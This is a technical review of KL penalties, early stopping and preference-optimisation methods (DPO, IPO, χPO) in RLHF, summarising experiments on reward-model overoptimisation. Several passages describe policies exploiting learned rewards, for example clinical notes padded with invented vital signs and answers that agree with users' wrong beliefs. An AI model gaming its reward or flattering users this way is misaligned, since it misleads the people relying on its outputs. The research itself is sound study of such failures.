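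Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference model. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 98%, 99% and 100%, and action B 2%, 1% and 0%. The pessimistic model gives A 98% and B zero, and asks a person for help with the remaining 2% probability.

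If the set includes the correct model of the trusted person, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds its true probability. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic model then also limits its divergence from the trusted person, and the policy never does anything that person would never do. Cohen and colleagues show that the correct model stays in the set with high probability if the criterion for excluding models is strict enough.

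The guarantee makes the agent somewhat less independent and less capable. When the plausible models disagree, the agent has to stop and ask, and in the extreme case it cannot act at all. An earlier theorem implies that it would ask less often over time, but people would still have to be available. Staying close to human behaviour could also prevent the agent from using superhuman methods. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

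### What the penalty makes easier to learn

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that including the KL penalty in the objective also reduces the number of labelled responses needed to learn a nearly optimal policy. The number needed to come within ε of the optimum grows in proportion to 1/ε when ε is small, instead of the usual 1/ε². Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

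"Optimal" here means the tilted distribution under the true reward, so the comparison leaves out whatever reward the penalty gives up.

The improvement comes from the smoothness of the tilt. Suppose a developer tilts towards a learned reward that differs from the true reward by a small error Δ(y). The resulting policy then falls short of the optimum by about

Var(Δ)/(2β).

With β = 0.1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 produce a shortfall of about 0.05 points, and errors a tenth as large produce a shortfall of 0.0005. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the shortfall is too. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the policy from the best response to another one, and the shortfall can be as large as the error itself.

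The benefit shrinks as β gets smaller, because the faster rate then requires a smaller ε. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of labels, which switches from 1/ε² to 1/(βε) only when ε is smaller than β, apart from constants. At β = 0.001, the developer would need an accuracy finer than a thousandth of a point for the faster rate to apply.

Their algorithm collects labels in two stages. It fits a reward model to labeled responses from the reference model, tilts the reference model towards that reward, collects labels on the new policy's responses and refits the reward model to all the data. The first stage needs labels in proportion to D²/β², where D measures how wrong a reward model that fits the reference model's responses can be on other responses. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the developer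 can compute the tilted distribution exactly. For pairwise comparisons, it also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and the bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Because the theorem assumes an exact tilt, it covers learning the reward but doesn't address whether training with PPO, GRPO or early stopping reaches the optimum.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a trained policy's measured score on the penalised objective and its score under the true reward and the exact penalty. The policy need not be optimal in any sense, so the bound also covers one from a stopped run. With high probability, the gap is at most the sum of three terms.

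One term is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer tests more prompts and responses. This error is at most 0.07 with 95% confidence when rewards are between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, log ratios are clipped at 10 nats, and the developer tests four responses to each of 10,000 prompts.

Another term covers errors in the learned reward. It is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution multiplied by a coverage coefficient. If the prompts are the same and the training responses came from the reference model, the coefficient is

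C = √E[(π(y)/π_ref(y))²], with y drawn from π_ref.

The bound requires C to be finite, but C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. The policy that gives the one-in-a-million output a probability of 9.5%, within a KL budget of 1 nat, has a C of about 95. If the learned reward is a full point too high on that output and exact everywhere else, its root-mean-square error on the training distribution is only 0.001. But the policy's average learned reward is 0.095 too high, which is as large an error as the bound allows. Limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence, D₂, limits C directly, because C = e^(D₂/2). A limit of 1 nat would keep C below 1.65.

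The remaining term comes from clipping, which limits how much a single log ratio can count. Developers often clip to reduce the noise that a few extreme values add to the estimated penalty, but this understates the penalty for the outputs whose probability has risen most. If a policy gives the one-in-a-million output a probability of 76%, its log ratio is 13.5 nats. Clipping it at 10 makes the penalty 0.27 points too small at β = 0.1, and more test data does not reduce this error.

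Tang and colleagues also allow for choosing a policy after seeing the test results, as developers do when they stop early at the best checkpoint. If the developer fixes a list of M checkpoints in advance, the choice adds log M inside the square roots of the sampling term. With 20 checkpoints, the sampling error in the example rises from 0.07 to 0.09. Choosing among several checkpoints therefore adds little sampling error, but a developer who compares them by the learned reward can still end up picking the one that best exploits the reward model's mistakes.

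## Experiments that optimise past the peak of true quality

Researchers need to measure true quality throughout a training run, including long after most developers would have stopped, to see when the policy begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Human ratings are too expensive for this, because measuring small differences in quality takes many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, and most later experiments copy this design.

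### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each of these learned rewards and recorded both the learned reward and the gold score throughout. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

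The experiments optimised either with PPO, without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the starting policy and involves no training.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so sampling this way makes a response n uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the responses kept, and the average of log u is −1/n. Therefore, if there are no ties,

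KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Raising n to 60,000 brings it only to 10.0.

### Where the gold score peaks

In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the learned reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

PPO: R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). The score is back to its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For PPO, a − b log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b e^(a/b − 1). The score returns to its starting level at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

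If a = 1 and b = 0.5 for PPO, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. If b falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to 20 nats. Gao and colleagues found that b was smaller for larger reward models and that, for PPO, the value of a hardly changed, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

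PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so knowing a safe KL limit for one method does little to help set one for the other. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the learned reward would make the true reward rise more slowly than the learned reward, but would never make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

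### The penalty that acted like early stopping

To study the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with several penalty coefficients. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold score, so all the extra learned reward was error.

With a strong enough penalty, the KL divergence and the gold score both levelled off during training. But a developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty affected the gold score in the way early stopping would. Because the penalty also widened the gap between the learned and gold scores, they left it out of all their other PPO experiments.

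This result differs from the exact equivalence under mirror descent, where a stopped run and a penalised run have the same policy. Here the policies must have differed, because their learned rewards did. The penalty worked as intended, in that the penalised runs got more learned reward for each nat of drift, but the extra reward brought no gain in true quality.

A reader made the same observation in a forum discussion that Gao opened under the username leogao, noting that the two methods seemed to produce different policies that happened to score equally on the gold model. If so, the equivalence should break down as the learned reward improves, because a policy that earns more of an accurate reward is better. The authors had no firm explanation. One guess was that penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given divergence and find extra ways to exploit the reward model during them, in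 which case the gap might vanish with a good enough reward model.

Another reader asked for the KL divergence between a stopped policy and a penalised one, which would have measured their similarity directly. The authors did not have this figure, and explained that by "equivalent to early stopping" they meant only that the curves of gold score against KL divergence overlapped.

The paper warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. On the forum, the authors said they had seen other settings fail to produce the result, though they had also seen it recur in other environments. They were less confident in it than in the paper's other findings. The result is too weak to support the general claim that KL penalties and early stopping are interchangeable.

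The runs without a KL penalty were also restrained, because PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the original policy. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

### What a gold model shows about people

A gold model allows a cleaner test of over-optimisation than human ratings usually do. Researchers can score any policy at any point in training, however strange its outputs, and they know that the labels agree with the standard used for the final evaluation. If the gold score falls, optimisation has made the policy worse by the standard the labels were meant to convey.

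But the design leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. leogao writes that this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. For example, a gold model that perfectly reproduced the preferences of the labellers who favoured copied summaries would score copying as an improvement.

The gold and learned reward models may also make the same mistakes. In the original experiment, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the gold model supplied every label. A policy that exploits a shared weakness raises both scores, so the exploit looks like a real improvement. The labels were also more consistent than those of human labellers, who often disagree. The peak in the gold score is therefore good evidence that overoptimisation happens, but people might notice a decline at a different KL divergence.

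### Resetting the reference model

Some later experiments suggest that the path a policy takes during training matters more than Gao and colleagues' result implies. In work from February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference model. In theory, resets offer no advantage over a weaker penalty, because each stage that reaches its optimum multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r(y)/β) before normalisation. This means k stages with penalty β have the same optimum as a single stage with penalty β/k. For example, five stages at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as one at β = 0.06.

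Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied 278,496 comparisons. They used a variant of GRPO and tuned the penalty separately for runs with and without resets. The table shows the share of test posts on which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
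|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference model | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model helped a great deal in three cases and not at all in the fourth. A weaker fixed penalty did not match resets on Pythia 1B. The team also tried keeping the original reference model and lowering the penalty to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third, and so on. This schedule has the same optimum as resets at every stage. It did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets, so its gap with resets must come from how the policy reaches that optimum.

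They think the late part of each stage matters most. After a reset, the learned reward climbs quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the policy settles in a flatter region, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's outputs. Longer stages gave a better trade-off between gold score and KL divergence, though 400-step stages took too much compute. If this explanation is right, stopping each stage as soon as its reward levelled off would have lost much of the benefit.

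The code put the penalty in the loss function instead of subtracting it from the reward. Shah and colleagues found that training with the penalty there may not optimise the intended objective. The runs may therefore have had targets other than the tilted distributions, which could explain some of the advantage of resets.

Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. In that experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results, and the team stopped every run early based on its win rate on the training set. The team also tested explicit gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective. This steers training towards flat regions without a KL penalty.

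| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping alone | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Early stopping, KL penalty and resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Early stopping and gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The second and third rows help show whether a penalty does more than stop training early. If it only stopped the policy at a point that an unpenalised run also passes through, the best checkpoints would be equally good with and without it. At every size, the best checkpoint scored 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the penalty.

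### Weak and strong penalties on mathematics

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested penalties in training without a reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps, then fell while the reward on the training problems kept rising.

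In one experiment, researchers went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model, and resumed training with four penalty strengths. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still collapsed, but later than without a penalty. With β at 1, it neither collapsed nor improved. A second way of estimating the penalty gave the same pattern. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

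Huang and colleagues call this over-optimisation, but it is closer to ordinary overfitting, because the policy had found ways of solving the training problems that worked less well on new ones. The same kind of check marked the training and test answers, so there was no learned reward with errors to exploit, as there is in gold-model experiments. A penalty that delays such a decline could still help a developer who stops in time, and the weaker penalties did allow a brief improvement before the collapse.

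To see why the weaker penalties failed, the team measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 further steps. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref), which is the quantity the penalty uses, but reduced KL(π_ref‖π) much less. This pattern is expected if the policy drops some of the reference model's common responses, which the usual penalty does little to prevent.

Their own method, ARMOR, adds a correct answer from the reference model to each group of responses used in training and changes the objective to optimise a mixture of the policy and the reference model. Sampling the extra answers increases the compute needed to generate responses by about a quarter. After 200 more steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 43.0%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 37.0% to 48.1% in 220 steps. The team also used AIME 2024 to choose the checkpoints, which biases these scores upward, but accuracy on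 AIME 2025 improved too, from 15.2% to 18.1% for the first model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Adding the reference answers without the mixture kept training stable but at a lower accuracy, while training with the mixture alone eventually collapsed. Restoring answers that the policy would otherwise have dropped therefore stabilised training, which none of the four penalties did.

### Why the penalty results disagree

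The studies compare different things. Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at the same KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues compared each run's best checkpoint on AlpacaFarm, wherever in the run it occurred, and Huang and colleagues followed accuracy over time. Their results are compatible with the view that a weak penalty may only postpone a decline, but they conflict on whether the penalty can improve the best policy reached during a run.

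Differences between the training algorithms may explain the conflict. The PPO runs already limited each update, so a KL penalty may have added little. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so their algorithm reduced to a plain policy gradient with no such limit. Early stopping alone may be a weaker safeguard without that limit.

The AlpacaFarm comparison is also somewhat biased towards the penalty, because the team reported the best of two to five values of β for each model size, while a run with no penalty has no β to tune. The win rates without a penalty appear to come from one run per size. The 4-point gap on the smallest model could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, since the gaps are in a consistent direction and the one on the largest model is 8.6 points.

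The summarisation experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that true quality depends only on KL divergence. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, runs with resets had higher gold scores than runs with any fixed penalty the team tried. None of these studies included a fair test of the original claim, which would involve training with and without a penalty, using several random seeds and the same tuning effort, and then measuring how much the policies differ at equal KL divergence.

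The effect also depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. When a program checked the answers instead, final accuracy was nearly the same without a penalty (72.9%) as with one (72.4%). For a 0.5-billion-parameter model with program-checked answers, the penalty reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The team had not tuned the penalty for these tasks, so a weaker one might have reduced accuracy less.

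### How much optimisation the data can support

Where the gold score peaks also depends on how much data trained the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

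√min(log M, K).

The K term is the square-root limit for normally distributed rewards, σ√(2K), where σ is their standard deviation. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they provide no information about any others because the analysis assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. The best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, increasing K further cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises the largest useful K by about 2.3 nats.

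Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned rewards from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that could be reached with best-of-n and with the tilted distribution, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses.

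For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score under best-of-n and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small for the statistical test to distinguish. The evidence for √log M was stronger with the larger reward models. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%. The data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, and less clearly favour √log M over log M.

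If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. However, the fitted curves have a free intercept, so they do not test whether the gain is proportional to √log M. The match with the theory is also a little surprising, because the theory assumes that reward models cannot generalise to unseen responses. Real reward models can, and these had to do so on the new prompts.

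Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so their study shows how data limit an ideal penalty, but not whether PPO or an early-stopped run would follow the same law. The formula also levels off as K grows, and it describes how high the peak can be but not how steeply true quality falls beyond it.

### Which outputs to label

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, the final gold score is

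k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The gain from k rounds over a single round is b d log k. With b = 0.5 and the single-round peak at d = 2.72, two rounds would add 0.94 to the single-round score of 1.36. They did not test this prediction, and they expected the formula to fail for very short rounds.

The choice of which outputs receive the new labels also matters. Dandapanthula and colleagues (October 2026) point out that a sample of ordinary outputs rarely includes the unusual ones that a judge overrates. They propose envelope sampling, which starts from the policy that optimising against the current judge would produce. For each output, they calculate the highest probability it could reach if the judge's scores changed by up to a set amount. They then sample outputs for labelling in proportion to these values, which gives extra weight to outputs that are rare even under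 the optimised policy.

In the first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter model judged how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, including invented ones. GPT-5.6 stood in for physicians and labelled just eight notes. The team used these labels to revise the judge's instructions before training the policy with direct preference optimisation.

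When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after 128 updates, and average quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from envelope sampling, the share ended at 1.0% and average quality at 0.658. These figures are averages over three random seeds. No physician reviewed the notes, so the results show agreement with GPT-5.6, not clinical safety.

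The second experiment removed training error by using the exact tilted distribution. A 27-billion-parameter model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong one that the user had said they believed. Before tilting, it chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. The judge favoured agreement with the user, so tilting at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 labels from envelope sampling it was 2.1% at the same β.

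The original model's answers were nearly always right, so it took more than 14,000 draws from it to label both answers to all 58 questions, compared with about 450 draws from the envelope. On a question where the judge prefers the wrong answer, any tilt towards the judge's score makes the policy worse, so the best stopping point is before training begins. Neither a penalty nor early stopping can make training on that judge improve the policy on that question, but a label on the wrong answer can.

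## Direct preference optimisation and its reliance on early stopping

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) by rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling from the policy during training. The loss still includes the coefficient β, but the training code never computes a KL divergence, and how far the policy moves from its reference model depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

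### From the tilted distribution to a loss on pairs

Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, define the log-ratio gap

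h = log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)].

The gap h is zero before training, and training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e^h. The predicted probability that a person prefers y_c is σ(βh), so DPO minimises the average of −log σ(βh) over the data.

This is the loss for training a reward model, with βh in place of the difference in scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because every reward function equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, plus a constant for each prompt. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model and the data covered every pair of responses many times, the policy with the lowest loss would be the tilted distribution for the true reward.

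Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of βσ(−βh). The weight shrinks as the gap h widens but never reaches zero.

### Why one label sets no limit on the gap

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, and 80% of people prefer A. With β at 1 and many labels, the average loss is lowest when the policy gives A a probability of 80%. But preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and here that label will probably favour A. The loss on that label is log(1 + e^(−βh)), which keeps falling however large h becomes.

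| Policy's probability of A | Gap h | Many labels, β = 1 | One label, β = 1 | One label, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.626 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.929 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.382 | 0.001 | 0.406 |

When a pair of responses has a single label preferring A to B, the DPO loss approaches zero only as B's probability does, for every β above zero. A larger β makes the loss fall faster as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, but there is still no point at which the policy would settle.

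*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) argues that if people always prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite KL penalty. The data look the same if people prefer A only 80% of the time but every collected label happens to favour it.

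Ordinary reward models have the same problem, since their loss on a single label also keeps falling as the scores move apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less affected because reward models in practice underfit their data. The scores therefore stay finite, and an explicit KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO loses that protection because it trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one practice that can still limit the overfitting.

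They checked the argument on a toy policy with three responses and one label for each pair, where the labels formed a consistent ranking. Over 18,000 steps, DPO converged on always giving the top response at every β they tried. They also report that DPO eliminates a response that never wins a comparison. (The data printed for that test never include the third response, in which case neither loss would change its parameter, so the paper probably misprints them.)

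### A finite target for the gap

Their replacement, identity preference optimisation (IPO), minimises the squared error

(h − 1/(2β))².

The loss now has a minimum at a finite gap, even with one label. In the two-response example, the policy gives A a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the policy moves.

In IPO, the policy maximises the probability that a person would prefer its response to one drawn from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. This probability replaces the Bradley-Terry reward, and the target is the difference between two responses' rewards divided by β. If people always prefer A to B and the comparison policy picks each half the time, A's reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, so the target is 0.5/β.

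*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. This can happen because IPO's target is finite. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a rejected response that starts out 400 times as likely as the chosen one ends up 2.7 times as likely. Any method that keeps a policy close to its reference model can have the same problem, including an exact KL penalty.

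*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out a more serious problem: the loss fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 45% each and C 10%, and C appears in no comparison. At β = 1, a policy that gives them 56%, 34% and 10% has zero IPO loss, and so does one that gives them 6%, 4% and 90%. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.03 nats for the first policy and 1.76 for the second. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes a case in which an IPO minimiser has infinite KL divergence, because it gives some probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

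Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only when the comparisons cover every response the reference model can give, which is impossible for a language model. DPO also lacks a unique solution without this coverage.

### Decline within the first pass

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimisation in language models trained this way. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss stops falling once βh reaches 1) at seven values of β. The paper calls these values KL budgets, although β sets the strength of the penalty on divergence, not a limit on it. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

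Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, most runs peaked about a quarter of the way through the data and then got worse. That is about 180 steps with batches of 128 comparisons, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC showed a similar rise and fall with Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset.

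The one-label argument does not explain this well. During the first pass every comparison is new, so the model cannot yet have fitted any label repeatedly. SLiC's loss also gives no incentive to widen a gap beyond 1/β, yet SLiC performed much like DPO.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to how loosely the loss constrains responses outside the data. In one of their examples, one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is then minimised whenever the policy keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of A and B, even if nearly all the probability goes to an unseen response C. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two short sequences. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the preference data, although the results were noisy across runs. The experiment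 shows that such drift is possible, but not how much it contributed to the decline in the language models.

These experiments used small, older models, but later work found the same problem in newer ones. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on summaries labelled by a gold reward model. With a small β, DPO and most of its variants performed best after 30–40% of the data. Developers still use the approach, and Lambert includes direct alignment among the core methods in the September 2026 edition of his textbook. Researchers have tried to fix the problem by changing the loss function.

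### Adding a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. The coverage coefficient governs how much errors in the learned reward affect the trained policy, and a small chi-squared divergence from the reference model keeps that coefficient small, while a small KL divergence does not.

Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), penalises both divergences and takes one changed line in the code for DPO. Where DPO compares log z for the two responses, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO compares

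z + log z.

When z is large, the first term dominates, so the fitted reward grows in proportion to the probability ratio, whereas in DPO it grows with the ratio's logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make no response more than roughly 1 + 1/β times as likely as before, compared with e^(1/β) times under a KL penalty alone. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million harmful output could reach about 2.2% under the KL penalty, but only about nine in a million under the combined penalty.

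One of their examples shows why this matters when data are scarce. A reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 0.5%. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all remaining responses. About 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons contain neither rare response, so it is impossible to tell from them which of the two is better. If the wrong one has the higher fitted reward, the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 gives the worthless response a probability of 60% and has an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. The χPO optimum gives it 3% and averages 0.47. Even with the best choice of β, the tilted distribution averages only about 0.42.

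With a well-chosen β, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any other policy provably shrinks in proportion to C/√n, where n is the number of comparisons and C is that policy's coverage coefficient. DPO-style methods, by contrast, generally need good coverage of every policy that training might produce. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards, pairs sampled from the reference model, a network that can represent the optimum, and training that finds the minimum of the loss. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer does not know.

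The added term alone does not fix the one-label problem, because log z still goes to minus infinity as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore clip the difference between the two fitted rewards at twice the reward range, and the loss is flat beyond that point.

The χPO experiments used the Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds.

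| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO was far more robust to a small β and to extra passes, though it too got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. The same β also means a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so comparing the methods row by row favours χPO. At their best settings in the table they were about equal, with standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The experiment therefore shows that χPO forgives poor settings, and gives little evidence that it produces a better model than a well-stopped DPO run.

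### Reweighting the comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues reweight the pairs in the DPO loss. Near h = 0, the loss contains a term proportional to h². If the two responses came from the current policy, the gradient of that term would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, and DPO would have a real KL penalty built in. But the responses come from the reference model, so the two gradients align less well as the policy moves away from it.

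Importance sampling corrects for this. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

w = [π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] × [π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)],

which makes the old data stand in for fresh samples from the policy. If training has halved the probability of the chosen response and cut that of the rejected one to a tenth, the pair counts for only a twentieth as much. The correction is exact only if the policy and the reference model can produce the same responses. A few huge weights could also dominate training, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them, which gives up some accuracy for stability. (The printed formula sets a minimum weight, but the text describes a maximum.)

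In the summarisation experiment, the reweighted version, IS-DPO, kept improving or levelled off where DPO declined. At β = 0.01, χPO was the only older method that also avoided overoptimisation. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, the methods' results on general instructions and dialogue were closer.

| | Anthropic dialogue data, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
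|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

χPO did worse than plain DPO on two of the three tests, so its theoretical guarantee did not make it the better choice at an ordinary setting.

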